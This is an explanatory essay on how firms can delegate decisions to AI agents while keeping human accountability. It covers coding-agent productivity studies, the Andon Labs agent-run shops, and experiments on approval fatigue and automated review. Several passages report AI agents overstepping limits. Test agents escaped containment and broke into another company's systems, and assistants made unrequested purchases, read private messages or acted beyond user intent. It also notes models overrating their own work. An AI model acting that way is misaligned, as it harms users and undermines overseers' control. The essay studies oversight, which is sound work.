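*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an owner with no formal training in software engineering who used AI coding agents to build a system for a healthcare practice. The system handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

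She described each feature she wanted and approved a plan. One agent wrote the code, and another, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed it. She then tested the result on a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. She also decided which lessons from past mistakes the agents would carry into later sessions. She delegated the coding and most of the technical review but kept the decisions with lasting effects. Her arrangement combined ownership with human approval of consequential steps, so a firm can have both.

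This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The serious failures were in things she could learn about only from software. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report left out checks that had produced no result, so it would have shown a perfect score if 90 of 100 checks passed and the other ten never ran. In the worst incident, a monitor flagged a long but legitimate job as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system.

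Seeing results in total is therefore hard, because a number that reassures the owner may leave out the problem. This operator learned to test each check by recreating a failure and making sure the check caught it. The head of customer service could do the same by submitting an invented late claim every week to see whether it showed up in her figures.

The operator's checks covered 69 of 84 items in published security guidance that nobody had consulted when designing them. That is respectable for someone who couldn't have written the software herself, but it doesn't show that the system was secure. There was also no comparison project, so we can't tell whether her control led to fewer defects. Still, the case shows that an owner can keep control of important decisions without reading every line of code.

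### Whether ordinary management is enough

Some managers think they already do all this. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* asked an international panel of AI experts whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches; 69% agreed and 25% disagreed.

One dissenter, Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, pointed out that managers routinely delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and checking outcomes. Amit Shah of the AI company Instalily.ai argued that society already governs fast and opaque systems such as nuclear power and algorithmic trading. In his view, governance starts with naming the person responsible, and calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid doing that.

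The two sides are closer than they look from the percentages. Some of those who disagreed objected mainly to holding software accountable, and many on the other side also wanted people to remain responsible. An owner who sets limits, checks results and answers for them is doing ordinary management, so the sceptics are right that the principle is old.

The details of delegating to an agent still need work, because managers leave a great deal unsaid when they deal with people. An agent may need to be told to report that the same customer has returned five pairs of boots in a week, which a clerk would mention without being asked. Jai Ganesh of Harman International, who agreed with the statement, wanted firms to define which decisions an agent may make and how uncertain it must be before it escalates them.

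### Owners as scapegoats

A company could also name an owner just to have someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology, despite having had little control over it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame even though a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed.

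Suppose the shop's head of customer service first hears of the refund agent on the day it goes live. She can't change its settings, and the only report she gets is the monthly total. If the shop names her as owner and dismisses her in December, it has formally closed the accountability gap, but the people who could have prevented the overspending have learned nothing. Before then, she may also protect herself by demanding to approve every refund, as the US Air Force warns commanders in her position will, and the shop could lose the benefits of delegation.

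The UK laws offer some protection against this. The reasonable steps test lets a senior manager who did the job properly avoid punishment when something goes wrong anyway. The Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in the driving seat, who would otherwise be the obvious person to blame, at least until the car signals them to take over. A shop could likewise let its head of customer service refuse the role until she has the five powers listed above.

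Even an owner with full powers can lose the skill to use them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if agents handle all the routine work, people may remain accountable for the outcome while losing the experience they need to judge it. They suggest sending some tasks to people to keep them in practice. The head of customer service might settle 20 claims a month herself, which would take less than two hours at five minutes each.

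Companies can blame the software as well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some people said the agents had gone rogue. DeBardeleben argues that this description misplaces accountability, because the agents were still pursuing the goal they had been given. OpenAI had told them to attempt advanced hacking, had made them less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed.

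## What faster decisions gain at once and cost later

Owners usually let an agent act without asking because it is faster. If a deadline is too short for any person to meet, even an imperfect agent may be worth using, because otherwise nobody would decide in time. Getting more done because nobody has to wait is a weaker reason, because the owner may have to fix some of the work later.

### Deadlines that nobody can meet

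Collision avoidance between airliners is the clearest example of a decision that must be made too quickly for a central authority. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by planning several minutes ahead. If that fails, a collision avoidance system on board each aircraft detects the danger and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to the crew to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

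On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seconds later, the onboard systems told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator.

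The aviation writer Albright (2012) points out that US rules already required pilots to put the onboard system first, while international rules did not address the question. Eighteen months before the Überlingen collision, a trainee controller in Japan had contradicted the system in much the same way, and two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by 35 feet. FlightGlobal reported that after Überlingen, the German investigators recommended that international rules require pilots to follow the advisory whatever the controller says. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires this, except where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft.

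The reason is close to Hayek's. FlightGlobal explains that the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than the onboard system, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. By the time the controller has seen the problem and spoken, the situation may have changed.

This authority is very narrow, though. *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots to obey the controller until an advisory sounds, and criticises crews who changed course after only a warning of nearby traffic. The captain also remains responsible for avoiding a collision under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*. The system only gives the instruction, and the crew has to carry it out. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls the crew's timely response the most important factor in how well the system performs. The software decides and a person acts, which is the reverse of an approval prompt.

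The refund desk has no deadline like this. Even if a customer needs new boots for a trip tomorrow, a clerk can still answer her today.

In cyber defence, software can stop an attack before a person is ready to act. Suppose an intruder needs 20 minutes to get from a stolen password to an online shop's customer database, and the engineer on call needs 30 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the alert. Software that blocks the account after one minute saves the database. If the alarm is false, an employee loses an hour's work, which costs perhaps $200. If a stolen database would cost $2 million, blocking the account is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1 in 10,000. Taking the whole website offline would require much better evidence, because a false alarm would cost far more.

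The argument depends on how fast intruders move compared with engineers. Many published figures come from security software vendors, who benefit if customers believe that people are too slow. An organization would do better to time its own staff in a drill.

### More work from the same people

Most work that companies delegate to agents has no deadline that people can't meet, so the case for speed rests on output. The best evidence comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before so many people were using AI. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that take a task and work alone. For developers who adopted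 all three, output rose as follows:

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a product customers can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

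A simple version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort available to review and release it. If both matter equally, final output is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, Y also starts at 1. Doubling the code then raises final output by only 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the same people still have to handle it all.

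Customers may gain even less. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

It's also hard to measure how much time agents save. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research group METR, AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought the tools were probably speeding developers up more than they had a year earlier, but it could no longer measure the effect well, partly because more developers were refusing to join a study that required some work without AI. In a survey METR (2026) published that May, respondents estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable, up from 1.3 times a year before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew people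 had overestimated the benefit in the past.

If the stages handled by people are the bottleneck, a company could delegate those too. Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help. Delegating review would capture more of the gain if review mostly adds delay. But if reviewers catch mistakes that matter, the company will have to deal with the consequences of missing them later.

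### What the extra code costs later

He, Miller and colleagues (*Speed at the Cost of Quality*, 2025) looked for such drawbacks in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that used the same programming languages and had similar histories of activity but had not adopted Cursor. They subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters to remove trends that affected all the projects.

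In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines of code, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to understand, rose by 42%. Both of these increases lasted.

Some of this comes from having more code. He et al. found that growth in the projects accounted for most of the extra warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects that had grown in similar ways without Cursor.

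They also found that complex code slows later work, which suggests that the early speed contributed to the later slowdown. But by their estimate, complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the speed gain, far more than it did, so complexity can't fully explain why the gain faded. They think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. If so, the gain ended because people stopped delegating, while the added complexity remained in the code.

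*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found a similar result with more independent agents, which submit whole changes to a project. Commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77% where an agent was the project's first visible AI tool. Where developers had already been using an AI code editor, the average gain was close to zero. Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. Projects that adopted agents had already differed from the comparison projects in some months before adoption, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

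How much complexity agents add may depend on the instructions people write for them. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the projects that had started with agents. Complexity rose by 53% in projects whose files contained no instructions for AI tools, and by 27% in those with some, such as coding rules. An owner could write such rules in an afternoon. However, fewer than 4% of the projects with instructions had them before the month they adopted an agent. Teams that write rules may also be more careful or use better models. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

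Complexity scores and warnings are only indirect signs of trouble. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined what happened to the code itself, following changes by five agents for 90 days after projects accepted them. Projects reversed 11.5% of changes written by people, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. No agent's code needed more follow-up work per line than human code.

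Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects for 13 months and sorted later code changes by purpose. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but they fixed bugs in agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

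The two findings are compatible, because Kraishan counted follow-up work of every kind, and that total could hide a shift towards repairs. Neither researcher could control which jobs teams gave to agents, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of jobs agents were given.

Agents add to repair work because their code needs bug fixes more often, by 1.3 percentage points, and because they produce more of it. Suppose a team that used to write 10,000 lines by hand has agents write 20,000. At Xia and Miller's rates, the number of lines that need a bug fix within 180 days rises from 270 to 800, so repairs roughly triple while output doubles. The extra software may be useful enough to justify this, but the team has to plan for the repairs, since people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written code.

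Xia and Miller also found that for every additional 10 percentage points of a project's changes merged without review, agent-written code needed about 6% more later maintenance relative to human code. This suggests, though not strongly, that review does more than cause delay. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, and the six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation.

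Some errors stay hidden until somebody relies on the result. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing code for economic statistics. The agents eliminated almost all failures in which the code crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and gave a wrong number. An error like this raises L, the cost of a mistake in the break-even rule for refunds, long after the shop has saved on review.

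Most of these studies cover tools from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The drawbacks may now be smaller, but people may also be reading a smaller share of the code.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Software that acts fast enough can do harm before anyone understands what is happening. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the SEC, the US financial regulator.

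Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To prepare for a new trading scheme, a technician installed new code on its servers but by mistake updated only seven of the eight. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. The old code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

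People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't generally read such messages. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. It also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the program while it was trading, and one attempt removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began making the same mistake.

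By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it sold shares it didn't own. If these positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block could have reacted in that time, which is too short for a person watching a screen.

The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. So the most valuable decision was one a person could have made slowly, days before the first trade. Requiring someone to approve every order would have destroyed the business, but a second technician and a working limit would have cost little.

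In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013), much less than its trading loss.

Knight's program followed fixed instructions and was not an AI agent. An agent might have detected that the orders were already complete, but it can also make mistakes that no programmer wrote into it. It therefore needs an automatic limit at least as much as Knight's program did.

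### Shops run by an agent

Knight's software had one narrow task, whereas Andon Labs, the startup behind the Stockholm café mentioned earlier, has been testing whether an agent can run an entire business and keep the commitments a human owner normally would. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office around mid-2025 and moved on to shops and cafés within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

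In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna's responsibilities include hiring, stock, prices, customers and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

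The founders, however, signed the lease themselves before giving Luna its instructions, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Blooloop's *Andon Market* also describes Andon Labs signing for the space and then handing it over.

KTVU reported that in its first two weeks Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Early sales came to only about $2,000. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said that Luna could do each of the basic tasks but might be missing something more strategic.

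The café had similar trouble. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) passes on Andon Labs' account of how its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

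Anyone in the kitchen could see that there was no stove. Mona made the decisions, but the baristas had the local knowledge, so the café was more like a business run from a distant head office than one that decides at the point of execution. The tomato order went wrong in a different way, because it solved the immediate problem of spoilage at the expense of the sandwiches the café was supposed to sell.

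These are anecdotes from the opening weeks of two small businesses, and Andon Labs benefits from the publicity. New human managers also order too much. A few weeks can't show whether an agent can keep a commitment for three years, which on Jaques's scale is a plant manager's job. Andon Labs made that commitment itself when it signed the lease, and it would still owe the rent if it switched Luna off.

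## Whether people can check agents at the speed agents work

Many of the drawbacks of fast decisions would disappear if someone caught each bad action before it took effect. An approval prompt gives a person the chance to do this by making the agent wait for a yes or no. But an agent can send dozens of prompts in one session, and recent experiments suggest that people soon approve them without much thought.

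### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

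Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Using both auto mode and human review would hardly have helped. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers blocked only 6 of them. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too, so a person is a weaker backup than one would expect from the separate rates.

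Catch rates this low would raise the error cost at which it pays to have a clerk review refunds. In the earlier example, a clerk who caught two thirds of the agent's mistakes was worth paying for when a wrong decision cost more than $100. That threshold rises to about $490 if she catches 13.6% of them, and to about $1,330 if she catches 5%. Refund claims are easier to read than computer commands, so clerks may catch more, but the shop would have to measure that.

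### The new default

People who get too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Anthropic also found signs of it in ordinary use. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions. That is weak evidence by itself, because most of those actions are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with approval prompts switched off, so for many users the alternative to automated review is no review.

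On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

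Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is good advice only if people check those few changes much more carefully than the testers checked theirs. That's plausible, since someone who sees three such prompts a week doesn't have a long run of routine prompts to get used to. But the experiment didn't test this.

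### How far the figures can be trusted

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the company benefits if customers let agents run longer. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. A developer whose customer database is at stake might read more closely.

The 89% means little without the share of safe actions blocked by mistake, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes in the same account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

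The comparison of real sessions is even weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but the company doesn't say how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then out of 10,000 of each, it would have flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About 6 of those manual sessions and 7 of those auto mode sessions would contain such harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse.

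The experiment with testers doesn't have this problem, and its result is so lopsided that correcting for the other limits probably wouldn't reverse it. It is good evidence that people are poor at spotting a rare dangerous command while doing something else, but weaker evidence about people who are paying attention.

### A day with an assistant that overreaches

Another experiment from the same month had less discouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

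Participants used one of three permission designs:

| Permission design | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who saw every action approved about 40% of the overreaching ones and 94% of the required ones, so they weren't refusing at random.

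In the second design, the model correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. Claude Code's auto mode avoids such approvals by blocking actions itself, although it also blocks some that the user would have wanted.

The third design did worst, which is surprising because fatigue doesn't affect a written rule. Each participant wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". This postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and participants then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw.

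That rate is high partly because anyone who had written "never" got no prompt, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But even counting the actions that the rules settled automatically, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on everything. Yan cannot explain the rest of the difference. Some of it may come from recruitment, because later participants all went into the group that wrote rules.

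None of the tasks required the assistant to read private data, so a rule of "never" would not have blocked any of them, yet only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. They couldn't know which tasks would come up, so "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice. They also felt as much in control as the other groups did, which suggests that a shop shouldn't judge its safeguards by how confident its staff feel.

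### Why the two results differ so much

People blocked about 60% of the bad actions in one study and 13.6% in the other. Tiredness can't explain most of this gap, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early in a session. The seriousness of the actions can't explain most of it either. Some of the overreaching actions in the first study were harmless or even welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Without that call, the first study's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%, and the gap between the studies grows.

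The rarity of dangerous commands is a likelier cause. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were bad, so participants had good reason to suspect the next one, while the testers saw only one dangerous command among many routine ones. The testers were also trying to finish some coding, which each prompt interrupted, whereas Yan's participants only had to supervise. Finally, a plain description such as "buy a $25 lounge pass" takes no technical skill to understand, but even a programmer may not see what a computer command will do.

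Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so the studies can't show how much each condition matters. But if the agent at the refund desk is right 97% of the time and a clerk approves its payments between other jobs, most of the conditions put her closer to the testers' position. Her one advantage is that refunds come in plain language.

### Does oversight wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the case against fully autonomous agents described earlier. That case relied on people keeping some control, and here they ask whether people can use that control.

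One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A clerk who would refuse a late claim if she were deciding alone may pay it because the agent recommends paying. Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect the first prompt of the day, so it may help explain why even fresh testers missed so much.

Another problem is loss of practice, which Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when it fails and she has to take over. Suppose the refund agent handles every ordinary claim for a year and passes only suspicious ones to a clerk. She then has to recognise what is unusual about a claim, having seen few ordinary ones that year to compare it with.

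Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan the user must keep in mind. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers, so people do seem to get better at supervising over months. But the testers got worse within a single session, and experience may not prevent that.

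The paper reports no trial of its own. It argues from other people's research, some of it about tasks quite unlike supervising an agent, such as writing essays with a chatbot. It recommends keeping people in charge and giving them better support, including clearer displays, well-timed checks, breaks, regular practice without AI and reviewers who gain nothing from approving.

### Testing the remedies

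The most encouraging trial is of better information. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, an agent might ask to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks fine, but the user had said to send only summary totals, and several steps earlier the agent had filled the report with raw invoice data. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

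| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

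Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The further gain from replacing the log with the summary could be due to chance. The summary also made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, with reviewers approving 7 of 30 such requests using either display.

The shop's clerk would have time for the longer reviews if they covered only the 400 claims a month above $100, since an extra 17 seconds on each adds less than two hours a month.

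Wrong refusals are a bigger worry when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose only one request in 100 is unsafe. At the rates in the table, out of 10,000 requests, reviewers shown the summary would refuse about 31 more unsafe ones and about 580 more legitimate ones than reviewers shown the short description. In practice, they would probably refuse fewer of both, because Hossain and colleagues expect people to start approving requests out of habit when unsafe ones are rare. The trial can't show how much of the benefit would remain.

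A clearer display can even make people more confident in an agent's wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's method looked reasonable.

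Well-timed checks save people time when they supervise agents. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% sooner with checks at calculated points along the way than with one check at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. An early check helps because people can correct a mistake at step 3 before it spoils the next 20 steps. The trial measured time and preference, so it is better evidence that these checks speed up corrections than that they catch dangerous actions.

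A shop could test its own reviewers by planting known errors among the requests, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends. If the shop plants 20 false claims a month and its clerk catches 17, her approval is some evidence that a claim is genuine. If she catches three, she is doing about as well as the testers did. Planted errors also make bad claims less rare, which may keep her alert.

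*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. This protects the quality of checking but sacrifices some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

### Plans, limits and totals

People may check agents better by making fewer, larger decisions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them from the researchers' own company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers focused on setting limits, agreeing a plan with the agent and reviewing the finished code, and rarely watched the agent work. How closely they reviewed the code depended on the stakes. One approved "every single line" of code for shared systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on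 prototypes.

A plan is practical to review because there is only one to read. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they engage with them but not that they can spot flaws, since someone may reject a sound plan just to ask for something different. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, three of which came with flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group.

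Letting people edit the assistant's plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality, mainly because people made good plans worse. Editing did help with one plan that put two currency trades into a single step, which led the assistant to make only one of them. Of the people who could edit that plan, 10% to 13% got the right result, while none of those who couldn't did. The agent is old by current standards, but there is little reason to think people have become better at reviewing plans since.

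Relying on the plan afterwards is also risky. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated it as a faithful record of what the agent had done, which it may not be.

Limits seem best suited to an agent's speed, because a person sets them once, without time pressure, and software applies them every time. In Yan's study, "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to pay attention. But people avoid committing themselves to firm limits. For example, a shop might tell its agent to ask about anything unusual, which sets no real limit, instead of banning refunds after 30 days with named exceptions.

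The case for checking totals is based more on reasoning than on trials. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information to judge by. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often review works.

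One proposed file system holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them all together. It still asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. Agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the user could still accept or reject the changes.

The shop could do something similar by holding each day's refunds until six in the evening. Its owner could then review them together and stop the payments if she noticed a run of late claims. Customers would wait a few hours longer, and she would still need to test her report with invented claims.

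### When software does the checking

If software checks single actions better than people do, the shop may sensibly let software check them. But when a clerk approves a payment, the shop at least knows who approved it. With automated review, perhaps nobody at the shop has seen the payment, and the company that made the agent may also have made the reviewing software.

Better detection of danger won't settle every case, because the reviewer must also judge what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier account, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it erase the history, and may never have considered the question.

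Whoever turns on automated review also accepts that some bad actions will get through. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test. Neither the reviewing model nor the refund agent can be held responsible for the actions that review misses, so someone has to decide that the rate is acceptable, keep testing whether it still holds, and put right the harm. It would be unfair to leave that to a clerk who clicked yes after 50 other prompts, when about 19 in 20 testers in her position did the same.

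## Whether agents stay within the authority they are given

A shop can manage with weak checking if its agent does good work and stays within its limits. Good work doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within them, because a very capable agent may find a way around a limit that a less capable one would miss.

### How good the work is

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A company that chose between them on benchmark scores would have missed this gap. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's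 level at analysing a data centre.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference could matter a great deal for delegation, because an agent that overrates its own decisions may not escalate the ones it gets wrong.

These tasks all come from one organisation, and most are probably harder to define than a refund. A score of 82% also doesn't mean that 18% of decisions were wrong. The shop would still have to measure its own agent's error rate before using the break-even rule.

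### Obeying the wrong person

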